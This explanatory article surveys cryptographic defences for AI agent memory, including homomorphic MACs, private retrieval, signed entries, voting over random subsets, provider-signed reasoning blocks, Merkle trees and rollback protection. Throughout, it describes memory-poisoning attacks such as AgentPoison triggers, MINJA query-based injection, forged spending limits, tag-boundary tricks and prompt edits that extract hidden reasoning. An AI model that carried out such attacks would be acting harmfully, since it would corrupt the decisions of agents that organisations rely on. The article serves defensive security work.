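Someone who has the ciphertext and the decrypted value knows everything in this equation except sk, and can usually solve for it. An agent's memory is exposed to this risk if the software decrypts the similarity scores and writes them to a log that the database operator can read. The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to a result before sharing it, which makes the result somewhat less accurate.

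### Tags that survive a computation

Suppose the agent asks the database for the total a buyer has spent this month. An ordinary MAC on each purchase cannot authenticate the total, because the total has no MAC of its own. The company could download every purchase and add them up itself, but then it would not need the database to compute anything.

Gennaro and Wichs (2013), in *Fully Homomorphic Message Authenticators*, showed how to compute a tag for the total from the tags of the purchases. Whoever writes an item uses the secret key to tag it under a label, such as "buyer 12, purchase 17". The database then combines these tags without any secret key. The resulting tag certifies that a value is the output of a particular program on the data with particular labels, so a correct total for buyer 13 fails the check if the database returns it for buyer 12.

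Their construction uses HE to hide test questions among the real ones:

1. The company secretly chooses half of n positions as test positions.
2. To tag one bit of data, it makes n ciphertexts. In the test positions it encrypts 0, using randomness derived from the secret key and the label, so that it can make the same ciphertexts again later. In the other positions it encrypts the real bit.
3. The database runs the program separately in each position and returns the n results as the tag.
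4. The company recomputes the test positions and checks that they match exactly. It also checks that all the other positions decrypt to the claimed answer.

To get a wrong answer accepted, the database would have to change every real position and leave every test position alone, but the encryption hides which positions are which. With four positions, there are only six possible arrangements to guess from, but with 128 there are about 2¹²⁴.

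This does stop forged writes, because an outsider cannot make a tag for a new entry. But in the basic version, checking an answer takes as much work as computing it, and the security proof assumes that the attacker never gets to test whether forged tags pass. Gennaro and Wichs say that in practice the user must stop using the scheme after the first tag that fails. An outsider could then disable the memory with one bad write. The scheme can be made to tolerate a fixed number of failures by adding one ciphertext to each tag per failure, but this only postpones the problem. *Practical Homomorphic MACs for Arithmetic Circuits* (Catalano and Fiore, 2015) offers more practical constructions that support fewer kinds of computation.

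Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, which is a problem when several companies share a memory. *Leveled Fully Homomorphic Signatures from Standard Lattices* (Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs, 2017) uses signatures instead. A user signs a set of data x and uploads it. The server computes y = f(x) and derives a short signature certifying that y is the output of f on the signed data. Readers can check this signature with the user's public key. "Leveled" means that the user has to fix in advance how many steps deep the computation may go. The signatures do not encrypt the data, so a company that also wants secrecy has to add encryption separately.

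### Proofs that the database computed correctly

In verifiable HE, the server accompanies each encrypted result with evidence that it ran the right computation. Viand and colleagues add a fifth algorithm to the usual four:

Verify(sk, c_y, τ_x, τ_y) → accept or reject.

Here c_y is the encrypted result, τ_x is a tag the client made when encrypting the input x, and τ_y is the server's evidence. The client decrypts only if the check succeeds. The main requirement, soundness, is that an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting the client to accept a result that does not decrypt to f(x).

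The evidence can be a homomorphic MAC or a zero-knowledge proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the client that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If the client trusts the processor's maker, the computation can instead run in an enclave that certifies which program it ran.

All of this concerns the computation, but a forged memory entry is part of the input. If an outsider replaces the encrypted limit of 5 with an encrypted 9, an honest database can compute with the 9 and prove that it did so correctly. Verification detects the forgery only if the client still has the tag τ_x for the original entry, or some other reference that the outsider could not replace along with the entry.

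Viand and colleagues describe a similar gap when the server contributes its own data, which the client cannot see. The proof shows only that the answer follows from the client's input and *some* input from the server. They give the example of a server that hides certain Wikipedia articles from a private search and still supplies a valid proof. If an agent searches someone else's knowledge base, the server could leave out the spending limit and still prove that it ranked the remaining entries correctly. Their framework can also require the server's data to meet a stated condition. For an agent's memory, a useful condition would be that every entry carries the company's signature.

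How much such proofs help keep the data secret depends on the standard of secrecy. In their conference slides, *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, Manulis and Nguyen (2024) recall that early research concentrated on what HE could compute and how fast, and settled for security against attackers who never see a decryption. Their paper, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024), proposes a stricter standard under which every computed ciphertext must be "linked" to the original inputs. Walter (2024), in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, credits them with showing that HE combined with a short proof of correct computation does not meet a standard called IND-CCA1, which requires data to stay secret from an attacker who could have other ciphertexts decrypted beforehand. Walter then defines a weaker kind of secrecy that the combination does achieve. Cryptographers have since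 built a scheme that meets this definition and lets anyone check the proof, although the time needed to make the proof grows with the square of the size of the computation.

Even this kind of secrecy would not prevent forged entries. In his online summary of *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, which he co-wrote, Christian Knabenhans points out that IND-CCA1 security does not guarantee that a result is correct.

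### Hiding the memory from the attacker

Torra and Bras-Amorós instead use hashes and signatures to detect changes to an agent's memory, and encryption to keep attackers from learning what it contains. For memories on servers that the agent does not trust, they add a method of retrieving an entry without revealing which one.

They base the argument for encryption on AgentPoison, the attack in which a trigger phrase brings planted entries to the top of the search results. They write the poisoned memory as

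D_poison = D_clean ∪ A,

where D_clean is the genuine memory and A is the set of planted entries. Finding a good trigger is easier for someone who knows the genuine entries, because the planted ones have to compete with them in the search. If D_clean is encrypted, the attacker has to guess.

Homomorphic encryption hides the genuine entries, which makes an attack harder to plan, but it does not stop anyone from adding a forged one. Many attacks need little knowledge of the genuine entries. An employee who wants a higher spending limit can guess what other employees will ask and plant an entry that closely matches it. The MINJA attacker never saw the memory and succeeded by sending queries. This proposal relies on signatures to reject forged writes.

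### One lying server out of two

The retrieval method, private information retrieval (PIR), uses two servers that hold identical copies of the memory and do not communicate with each other. Suppose the memory has four entries, v₁ to v₄, padded to the same length, and the agent wants v₂, the spending limit.

1. The agent picks a random selection of entries, say 1 and 3, and sends it to server A.
2. It sends server B the same selection, except that it switches the entry it wants in or out. B therefore receives 1, 2 and 3.
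3. Each server XORs the selected entries and returns one string. A returns v₁ ⊕ v₃, and B returns v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃.
4. The agent XORs the two strings. Entries 1 and 3 cancel out, which leaves v₂.

Each server receives only a random selection, so neither can identify the entry the agent wanted on its own. If the servers compare their selections, they can identify it immediately. Torra and Bras-Amorós implemented this in Python for a memory of logical facts and rules. With n keys in the memory, the agent sends n bits to each server and receives one padded value from each. They also built a single-server version, in which the agent hides its query among k − 1 random ones. That version sends less to the server but gives weaker privacy.

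PIR protects the question and leaves the answer open to tampering. If server B flips a pattern of bits D in its string, the agent computes

(v₁ ⊕ v₃) ⊕ (v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ D) = v₂ ⊕ D.

This is the weakness of counter mode again, and the right D turns "5,000" into "50000" even though server A was honest.

Unlike the outsider in counter mode, server B cannot tell which entry the agent wants, so it cannot target the spending limit alone. Any rule it uses to alter its answers is equally likely to affect every entry. If most entries begin differently, the result is usually a stray character in an unrelated sentence, but if the memory consists of spending limits in a fixed format, the same D raises any of them. Torra and Bras-Amorós's implementation also keeps retrieved entries in a local cache, where a false answer could be reused for later requests.

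Signing each entry before it goes to the servers solves this. The padded string then contains the text and its signature, and v₂ ⊕ D fails the signature check. With two servers, the agent can tell that something is wrong but not which server sent false data. Torra and Bras-Amorós mention schemes with more servers that use error-correcting codes to recover the right answer even if a few servers send false data.

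The agent also has to know which lookup key to ask for. In their example, a program checking whether Hypatia was mortal looks up the rules filed under "mortal", then the facts under "man" and "woman". An ordinary agent searches by meaning and does not know in advance where the spending limit is stored. It would first need a private way to compare embeddings, which again requires HE or a local copy of the index.

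### Where the text has to become readable again

AgentCrypt uses encryption to control who can read the data agents handle, not to stop forgeries. It has three levels, and Level 1 offers no protection. At Level 2, a tool fetches a value from the database and encrypts it before any language model handles it. The tool uses identity-based encryption, in which a description such as a person's role serves as the public key. The agents pass the ciphertext along, and only someone with the matching role can decrypt it. In one example, an HR agent tells an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but a mix-up of names leads the assistant to fetch Aaron's salary instead. Alice cannot read it because the tool encrypted it for Aaron's manager.

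Karthikeyan and colleagues tested 914 scenarios, including impersonation, prompt injection and messages sent to the wrong agent. The agents did the task correctly in about 84 percent of cases, and private data stayed protected in all of them. They state that AgentCrypt guarantees privacy but not correctness. If an outsider changes a limit from 5,000 to 50,000 in the table that the tool reads, the tool encrypts the false limit for the right person, who then decrypts it. An outsider who can insert messages between agents could also encrypt a false limit directly, which requires only the public parameters and the name of the role.

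The tags that specify who may read each value have the same weakness. When Karthikeyan and colleagues deleted tags from some of the data, the software halted on all 120 test queries without returning anything. But it cannot detect a tag that is present but wrong.

At Level 3, an agent can compute with private data as well as fetch it. Karthikeyan and colleagues' Cryptology ePrint Archive abstract describes this level as fully encrypted computation with techniques such as HE. In the standard version, however, the database agent works on readable data, and a wrapper encrypts only the answer. Only people who were allowed to see all the data used to produce the answer may read it. HE is an option for data that the agent must not see. A tool then computes sums or rankings on ciphertexts, and can convert the result so that a different person's key decrypts it.

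Someone has to decrypt an entry before a model can understand it as text. At Level 2, decryption happens where the recipient's key is held. If the recipient's agent has to compare the price of a 7,000-euro printer with the spending limit, the decrypted limit enters its context. In standard Level 3, the database agent has already read the limit.

A model can direct a calculation on numbers it cannot read. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving two models a list of encrypted numbers and tools for adding and multiplying them. The model only had to choose the right items and the right tool, and software outside the model decrypted the result. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 89 percent of tasks with encrypted numbers and 94 percent with readable ones, while GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded in 85 percent and 99 percent. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence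 about current agents, but the setup does not depend on which model is used.

A purchasing system could use homomorphic encryption (HE) to check a price against an encrypted limit and decrypt only "over" or "under". It could not handle a sentence like "Anything above that needs the finance director's approval" this way, because a model has to interpret the sentence. In principle, the model could run under HE, but Torra and Bras-Amorós describe such solutions as computationally demanding and available in practice only for small neural networks.

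A forged limit leads to a wrong answer in either case. If the outsider has changed the encrypted 5 to a 9, the private comparison shows the 7,000-euro printer as under the limit. To catch this, the company would need a homomorphic MAC or signature that covers the comparison. An ordinary signature is enough for an entry that the software decrypts as text, as long as the writer signed the entry before encrypting it and the software checks the signature before the text reaches the model.

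## Signing each memory entry and checking it before the model reads it

A separate program, called a signing service, can tag each entry when the agent saves it, and the agent's software can check the tag before the model reads the entry. *SMSR*, short for Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval, specifies such a system and tests it against outsiders and authorised writers. So far, the results come only from experiments by its sole author, the independent researcher Tarun Sharma, who has submitted the paper to the IEEE for possible publication.

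### How the tag works

For each new entry, the service computes the tag

τ = HMAC_K(text ‖ session ID ‖ timestamp),

where K is a secret key kept on the server and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. HMAC is a standard way of building a message authentication code (MAC) from a hash function, here SHA-256. It applies the hash twice:

HMAC_K(x) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ x)),

where H is the hash function and a and b are fixed, public patterns of bits. A developer who hashes the key and the text only once, as H(K ‖ x), lets outsiders extend entries. SHA-256 works through its input piece by piece, so anyone who knows the result and the length of the input can continue the calculation. An outsider could append "Printers are exempt." to the spending limit, after a few padding bytes, and compute a matching tag without the key.

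When an employee makes a request, the software recomputes the tag of every stored entry, discards any that fail the check, and searches only the rest. If it searched first and kept the five best matches, an outsider could fill all five places by adding a hundred untagged entries about spending limits. The check would then discard all five, and the model would receive no spending limit. Checking the whole store for each request takes more computation, though, and *SMSR* counts only one check per retrieved entry in its estimate of the overhead. A developer could instead have the software keep searching until it finds enough valid entries.

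Every legitimate program must also use the signing service. If a nightly summarising job writes straight to the database, the software discards its summaries. A developer who solves this by accepting untagged entries removes the protection for everyone.

### Why a filter on the text gives no guarantee

Sharma offers a proof that filtering out suspicious entries, though simpler than using keys, cannot guarantee anything in the worst case. The proof covers filters that admit or reject an entry based on the entry and the request, always making the same decision for the same pair. It assumes that for any request there is a fluent text whose embedding is close enough to the request's for the search to return it. An attacker with unlimited time can find such a text and add a false claim. In a long entry the claim hardly changes the embedding, so the search still returns the entry, and the text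 the filter checks reads like ordinary company prose.

The last step needs more than the stated assumption. A filter that rejects everything fits the definition, as does one with the correct limit written into it, yet neither ever accepts an input it should reject.

The conclusion does hold for a filter that has to admit genuine entries and has no other information about the company. If one company has a spending limit of 5,000 euros and another has a limit of 50,000, the entry "The spending limit is 50,000 euros per purchase" is forged at the first and genuine at the second. The filter receives the same text and request at both companies, so if it admits the genuine entry, it also admits the forgery. This version of the argument does not depend on embeddings. To tell the two cases apart, the software needs something that differs between them, such as a tag made with a key that the forger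 lacks.

Sharma also tested a filter that looked for banned words, unusual wording and entries unlike the others. Attacks got past it in 87 to 100 percent of trials. He built the filter himself from simple rules, so the result is weak evidence about trained classifiers, which may catch many attacks even if nobody can guarantee they catch them all.

### Fifteen company policies under attack

The main experiment in *SMSR* used an invented company, Nexora Corp, whose agent answers employees' questions about internal rules. Sharma wrote 15 scenarios on matters such as data retention, password lockouts and the largest expense that does not need the chief financial officer's approval. Each had a correct answer and a false one that the attacker wanted the agent to give. The memory started with ten genuine, tagged entries. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the agent and the judge that decided whether the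 agent had given the attacker's answer.

Outsiders added false entries directly to the database, as plain statements, sets of paraphrases, or claims hidden in what looked like research notes. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of trials. With the tag, none succeeded in 105 trials across the seven versions. This confirms that the software worked, but the result was largely expected because the model did not see any untagged entry.

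The outsider in this experiment could add entries but not change or delete existing ones. Checking an entry's tag would reveal changes to its text, but a deleted entry leaves no tag to check. Detecting deletions requires a record of the whole store, such as a Merkle tree, in which a single hash commits to every entry.

Authorised writers still succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of trials with the tag in place, because the service signs whatever the agent saves. Each figure comes from 15 trials, so 93 percent means 14 successes.

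### Outvoting a false entry that has a valid tag

The second part of *SMSR* tries to limit what one false entry can do, without working out which entry is false. For each request, the software does the following:

1. It retrieves the 20 valid entries closest to the request.
2. It picks 5 of them at random and has the model answer from those alone.
3. It repeats this until it has five answers, with a new random selection each time.
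4. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither".
5. The software returns an answer that has the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries is false, a selection of five misses it with probability 15/20, or 0.75. Each answer therefore has a 0.25 chance of coming from a selection that contains the false entry. In the worst case the model believes the false entry every time it sees it. The attacker then wins if at least three of the five selections contain it:

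10 · 0.25³ · 0.75² + 5 · 0.25⁴ · 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five selections contain the entry. Sharma tested this case in a memory with 20 genuine entries, and the attack succeeded in 8.0 percent of 450 trials (95 percent confidence interval, 5.8 to 10.9 percent). The rate was also 8.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An attacker who gets three entries saved does much better:

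| False entries among 20 candidates | Chance that a selection of 5 contains none | Upper bound on attack success | Candidates needed for a bound of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 40% | 68.4% | 57 |

Sharma did not test two or three false entries among 20. In a smaller memory with ten genuine entries and three false ones, the attack succeeded in 92.7 percent of trials, or 96.2 percent when the false entries were paraphrases of one another. An employee who wants a higher spending limit could create such entries by telling the agent the same false claim three times in different words.

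*SMSR* suggests limiting how many entries each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, which the software would recognise by their similar embeddings. A strict similarity threshold would block repeated lies, but it would also block genuine updates, such as a change from "The spending limit is 20,000 euros" to "The spending limit is 5,000 euros".

The bound also depends on how the software counts the labels. The proof assumes the attacker needs three of five answers, but the procedure picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth is labelled "neither". If ties went to the attacker, the worst case would be 36.7 percent instead of 10.4 percent. With seven runs, three malicious answers can win outright against two correct ones and two labelled "neither", so the 7.1 percent that Sharma calculates for that setting doesn't follow from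 the proof. The software could fix this by refusing to answer unless more than half of the runs agree.

Counting labels works better than comparing the wording of the answers. In one round of 15 trials, choosing the most frequent wording let the attack succeed 93.3 percent of the time, while counting labels on the same answers cut this to 13.3 percent. Models that were not given the false entry tend to produce many versions of "I don't know", whereas those that were given it repeat the same claim, so choosing by wording favors two identical false answers over three honest ones that are worded differently.

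The experiment's scenarios fixed the right and wrong answers in advance, but it is less clear where the labels would come from in a real company. The judge could mark "The limit is 50,000 euros" as malicious only if it had the correct limit to compare it with, in which case the agent would hardly need the memory. The software could instead group answers by what they claim and take the largest group. This would not require labels, and the reasoning behind the bound would still apply.

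Random selection excludes genuine entries as readily as false ones. If only one of the 20 candidates states the spending limit, three quarters of the selections lack it, and the chance that at least three of the five selections contain it is again 10.4 percent. The agent would usually reply that it does not know. The trials count this reply as a successful defence, since only the attacker's answer counts as a failure. Sharma also tested harmless questions, and the share answered correctly fell only from 90 to 85 percent. But this test used the ten-entry memory, where a lone entry appears in half of the selections. A question that depended on one entry should have failed about half the time, so most of the questions probably did not depend on one.

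A-MemGuard, an earlier defence, has a similar weakness. Sharma built a version of it that answers once with the memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. It let only 3.8 percent of attacks succeed in the same 450-trial comparison, but it offers no mathematical guarantee. If a model has no other information about Nexora's rules, its answer without memory will conflict with any entry about them, so this method should discard genuine entries as readily as false ones.

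In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, as in MINJA, and the agent wrote and signed the false entry itself. The entry reached the candidate pool every time. The attack succeeded in 65.3 percent of 150 trials without a defence and 5.3 percent with the random selections. Each trial included only one false entry, so the result doesn't show that the defence would stop a persistent attacker. The defence takes ten model calls per request instead of one. No human checked the labels in any of these experiments, although a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the first judge on 97.6 percent of 84 answers.

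### What the tag has to cover

A tag protects only the bytes that go into it, and those bytes must make clear where each field ends. If the service joins the fields without separators, an entry with the text "The spending limit in euros is 5000" and the session ID "0417" produces tagged bytes that contain "is 50000417". An outsider can then move the boundary by one character to get the text "The spending limit in euros is 50000" and the session ID "417". The joined bytes are the same, so the old tag is valid for the new entry.

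The usual remedy is to write each field's length in front of it. The genuine text is then "35:The spending limit in euros is 5000" and the altered one begins with "36:", so their tags differ. The formula in *SMSR* allows this encoding but does not require it. Sharma's security proof shows that an outsider cannot make a tag for a new string of bytes, so it applies to entries only if different entries always produce different strings.

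The formula covers the session but not the owner. Software can look up which user a session belonged to, but the list matching sessions to users must then be stored where outsiders cannot edit it. It is safer for the tag to also cover the owner and the entry's number and purpose, for the same reasons as in authenticated encryption.

The software uses the timestamp to determine which of two genuine limits is newer, so the signing service has to set it from its own clock. If authorised writers supplied the timestamp, one could date a false limit ten years ahead, and it would look like the latest one until then. The software still cannot detect from a signed timestamp that a newer entry is missing.

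As in authenticated encryption, the tag also has to cover the embedding. In a simplified example where embeddings have only two numbers, a request to buy a printer has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The entry with the current spending limit has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so its cosine similarity to the request is 0.96. Another entry says "For the trade fair in March, the limit is 50,000 euros" and has the embedding (0, 1), so its similarity is 0.6. If the tag covers only the text, an outsider can change the embedding of the trade-fair entry to (0.8, 0.6) and that of the current limit to (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarities are then 1 and 0. Both tags are still correct because the texts haven't changed, but the model now reads the trade-fair entry instead of the current limit.

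*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, proposes signed embeddings as one layer of defence. If the tag covers the embedding and the software checks every entry before searching, both changes fail the check. The software must then raise an alarm, because if it only discarded the two entries, the model would still lack the current limit.

Many databases round the numbers in an embedding to save space. The service then has to sign the rounded version, or the tag will fail on an entry that nobody has changed. The software could also recompute the embedding from the signed text when it reads the entry, but this takes another call to the embedding model, and small rounding differences between machines make an exact comparison unreliable. When the company switches to a new embedding model, the service has to tag every entry again.

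### One key for everyone or a key for each writer

A tag made with a single server key shows that the signing service accepted the entry, but not that the finance department wrote it. An attacker who takes over the purchasing agent's software may be able to sign false limits, since checking a MAC takes the same key as making one. A key-management service can reduce this danger by withholding the key and letting some programs check tags but not make them.

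If every writer has a private key, the purchasing agent needs only the public keys. Its software can then enforce a rule such as "accept spending limits only from the finance department". If an employee outside that department signs an entry claiming that the limit is now 50,000 euros, the signature is valid, but the software does not treat the entry as a limit. A shared tag cannot support this rule unless the signing service reliably identifies each writer and includes the writer's name in the tagged data.

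Personal signatures work poorly when an agent saves a summary instead of the original message. If the finance director signs a long message and the agent stores a one-sentence summary, the director's signature does not match the summary, and only the agent can sign it. The software could store the signed message next to the summary so someone can compare them later. For critical values such as a spending limit, it could save the director's exact words instead of a summary.

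*SMSR* leaves to future work systems in which one agent writes to another's memory. It says only that the first agent's output should carry a signature before the second agent treats it as a legitimate write.

### What companies check in practice

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers related to agent security. It found many studies of attacks and benchmarks, but weak coverage of the integrity of persistent memory, which signing is meant to protect.

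AWS's advice to add a MAC to sensitive records comes closest to the design in SMSR. Customers have to set this up themselves, using Amazon's key-management service. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* ranks companies on five levels. It puts encryption at rest at level 2 and HMAC checks on every read at level 4, so AWS regards these checks as an advanced measure.

According to AWS, when Amazon's memory service merges records, it also marks outdated ones as invalid and keeps them for later investigation. A customer's tag should therefore cover this status as well as the text. Otherwise, someone who can edit the records could mark last year's limit of 20,000 euros as valid again, and the record's tag would still match. The customer's software also has to sign each merged record after the service produces it.

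Microsoft focuses on checking memories before they are saved in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. It says classifiers look for hidden instructions and remove them, while a second check, called Task Adherence, compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted. Stored memories have the same encryption at rest as other mailbox data, and each update is recorded in the organisation's audit log. Microsoft doesn't list signatures on individual memories among its protections, but its design principles call for recording where each memory came from and checking retrieved memories for tampering.

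This emphasis makes sense for the attack Microsoft describes. In its example, a shared document contains hidden instructions, and days later an unrelated message causes the assistant to save content chosen by the attacker. Because the assistant writes the entry, a signing service would have signed it. Microsoft also runs the storage, so outsiders have less opportunity to edit it than they would with a database set up by a customer.

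OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its ten main risks for agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the co-lead for ASI06 describes the core issue as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. Signatures are a small part of the defences recommended in *OWASP ASI06*, a page about the risk by the security vendor PointGuard AI. The vendor suggests checking content when it is written to memory, separating users' memories, scoring memory entries by origin, letting unverified ones expire and having people review risky ones.

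OWASP also has an open-source program that sits between an agent and its memory and screens each read and write. According to *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), a news report on the project, the program uses SHA-256 hashes recorded earlier to detect changes made outside the normal path. As with any plain hash, this works only if the outsider cannot reach the recorded hashes.

### Reasoning blocks that the model's provider signs

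Companies that sell access to models have a related problem, in which the untrusted storage belongs to their customers. Anthropic's Claude reasons through a task before it answers. If it then calls a tool, the customer's software has to send the reasoning back with the tool's result so that the model can continue. Anthropic doesn't want customers to read the full reasoning or to make up their own.

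Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and returns it to the customer in a field named "signature". When the customer sends the field back, Anthropic's server decrypts it and verifies that Claude generated the reasoning. If Anthropic returned a block with its readable part empty, the server ignores anything the customer writes there and uses only the encrypted copy. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same field for customers who use Claude through Amazon. Despite its name, the field works more like authenticated encryption than a digital signature, because customers have no public key to check it with.

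The cryptographer Matthew Green tried to tamper with such blocks and reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that none of the fields seemed readable or malleable. He then considered whether someone could resend an unaltered block out of order, in another session or from another account. A tag that proves only who made a block does not prevent this, and in August 2025 Anthropic's *Extended thinking* described the signature as proof only that Claude had generated the block.

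Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that, for newer Claude models, the server now checks whether the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and all the messages before a reasoning block are unchanged. Each block also records the reasoning block before it, so a customer can drop the oldest blocks, but removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. If a message links to an image, the check covers the image's bytes rather than its address, so it fails if the image changes but not if the same image moves to a new address. When an entry in an agent's memory links to a document, the tag should likewise cover the document's contents, because a tag on the link alone does not protect them.

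By default, a mismatch produces an error that identifies the first block to fail. A developer can instead set the server to drop the affected blocks and list them in the response.

Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, which shares its title with the developer guide, says the company made the change because a customer could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its earlier reasoning, and competitors could use that text to train their own models. On some models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a block now also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. The server drops a block from any other account without reporting an error. The check on earlier messages applies to all customers on Fable 5.2, but on Sonnet 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since the end of August 2026.

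The check on earlier messages can protect a stored conversation as a side effect. If an outsider changes the finance department's limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros in the company's saved chat, the next request fails, provided a reasoning block follows the altered message. But the outsider can also delete the reasoning blocks, and the server then has nothing to check the messages against. The server can't require the blocks, because legitimate software sometimes leaves them out too. Anthropic, for example, recommends shortening a long conversation by replacing it with a summary and dropping the earlier reasoning blocks.

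An entry that the software retrieves from a memory database usually arrives in a new conversation, where no earlier block covers it. If that entry contains a forged limit of 50,000 euros and Claude reasons from it, the resulting block will pass every later check as long as the conversation, including the forged limit, stays the same.

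## Detecting replayed, deleted and withheld entries

A storage operator can replace an agent's current spending limit of 5,000 euros with last month's limit of 20,000 without a key. The old entry still has a valid tag, so it passes every check, and the agent orders a 7,000-euro printer without asking anyone.

The operator can also delete the limit. To detect either change, the software needs evidence about the whole store, and part of that evidence must be out of the operator's reach.

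### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, the software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁).

In a hash chain, the latest hash depends on every entry so far and on their order. If the operator edits, removes or swaps entries, all later hashes change. A chain suits a conversation log, which the software reads from start to finish anyway. Looking up one entry is slow, because the software has to recompute every hash from that entry to the latest one.

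A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the software computes

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(a ‖ b).

Suppose the spending limit is entry 3. The database sends the entry along with h₄ and a. The software hashes the entry to get h₃, computes b from h₃ and h₄, and computes the root from a and b. If the result matches the trusted root, the entry belongs to the store. The hashes h₄ and a are called an inclusion proof.

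Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a store of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. When the finance department changes the limit, the software recomputes only the entry's own hash and the 20 above it.

A tree can also prove that an entry does not exist if the software sorts the entries by name. If the operator claims that there is no "spending limit", the database has to show two neighbouring entries that it would fall between, such as "software limit" and "travel limit". The database cannot do this while the spending limit is in the tree.

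### Keeping the current root outside the store

An operator who restores the whole database from last month's backup also restores last month's root. Signing the root does not reveal the rollback, because last month's signature is still valid. Similarly, if the operator removes the last twenty entries from a chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The software must therefore get the current root from somewhere else. The root is only 32 bytes and need not be secret, but the operator must not be able to change it. A company with one agent on one machine could keep the root on that machine, if nobody can restore the machine from a backup too.

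The company could instead use a trusted counter that only goes up. Each signed root then includes a version number, and the software rejects version 412 if the counter is at 413. But the counter and the store have to change together, because if the software raises the counter and crashes before saving the new root, the store looks as if someone had rolled it back.

### How much a small trusted memory can check

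Manuel Blum and colleagues studied this problem in *Checking the Correctness of Memories* (1991), for a user who stores data in a large, unreliable memory. A program called a checker relays every read and write between the user and that memory, and has a small memory of its own that nobody can tamper with. For each read, the checker must return the value last written to that location or report an error.

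An online checker reports the error before the user relies on the value. A Merkle tree with a trusted root works this way. An offline checker may wait until the end of a long series of reads and writes, which makes its work cheaper. It stamps each stored item with a time and keeps two short fingerprints, one of everything it has written and one of everything it has read. Before each write it reads the old item, and after each read it writes the item back with a new time. For the spending limit in place 17, this could go as follows:

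1. The checker writes (17, 20,000 euros, time 1).
2. The finance department lowers the limit. The checker reads the old item and writes (17, 5,000 euros, time 2).
3. The agent asks for the limit, and the operator returns the item from time 1 again. The checker writes it back as (17, 20,000 euros, time 3).
4. At the end, the checker reads every place once more.

With honest storage, the checker reads each item it wrote exactly once, so the fingerprints match. Here it has read the item from time 1 twice, and the last reading can return only one of the other two items. The fingerprints will almost certainly differ, but the checker finds this out only after the agent has ordered the printer.

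Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that online checking cannot be much cheaper than a Merkle tree. If n is the size of the store, p the size of the trusted memory and q the number of stored items the checker accesses for each read or write, then

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q),

where O(q) means at most a constant times q. Unless the trusted memory is almost as large as the store, q must grow at least in proportion to log n / log log n. The proof shows that a more efficient checker could be used to compress random bits, which is impossible.

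Boyle and colleagues also proved that if reads take very little work, writes must take a lot. For example, a company could put the current version number in the tag of every entry. A read would then need only one tag and the trusted counter, but the signing service would have to re-tag a million entries on each write.

### Rollback, forking and enclaves

Security researchers call restoring an old state a rollback. In a related attack, forking, the operator shows different users different histories. The finance department might see a history in which it lowered the limit to 5,000 euros, while the purchasing agent sees one without that change. Both histories are internally consistent, and each side's check against the last root it saw succeeds. The two sides discover the fork only if they compare roots or consult the same trusted record.

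Running the agent's software in an enclave does not solve either problem. An enclave protects data in its working memory but loses that data when it stops, so it first saves the data to disk with authenticated encryption, which is called sealing. On restart, whoever controls the machine can give it an older sealed file. The file decrypts correctly, and any counter inside it is just as old. The operator can also start two copies of the enclave from the same file and send them different requests.

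### ElephantAgent checks the state before each request

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts earlier rollback protection to AI agents. Its reference is a numbered hash for each state of the agent's tools and memory, stored outside the agent's machine in a ledger that several enclaves maintain together. The ledger software is based on Nimble, an existing system.

A program called the Context Guard runs with the agent inside an enclave. After the user has approved the initial tools and memory, it handles each request as follows:

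1. It hashes the current tool descriptions, instructions, conversation history and protected files.
2. It sends the ledger a fresh random number. The ledger returns its latest hash and entry number, signed together with the random number so that nobody can replay an old reply.
3. If anything differs, it stops the request. Otherwise it gives the agent exactly the content it has checked.
4. After the agent has planned and called its tools, the guard works out the next state without saving it, and seals a note of the pending change.
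5. It sends the new hash to the ledger, which accepts it only under the next unused number.
6. Once it has a signed receipt, it saves the change on the agent's machine.

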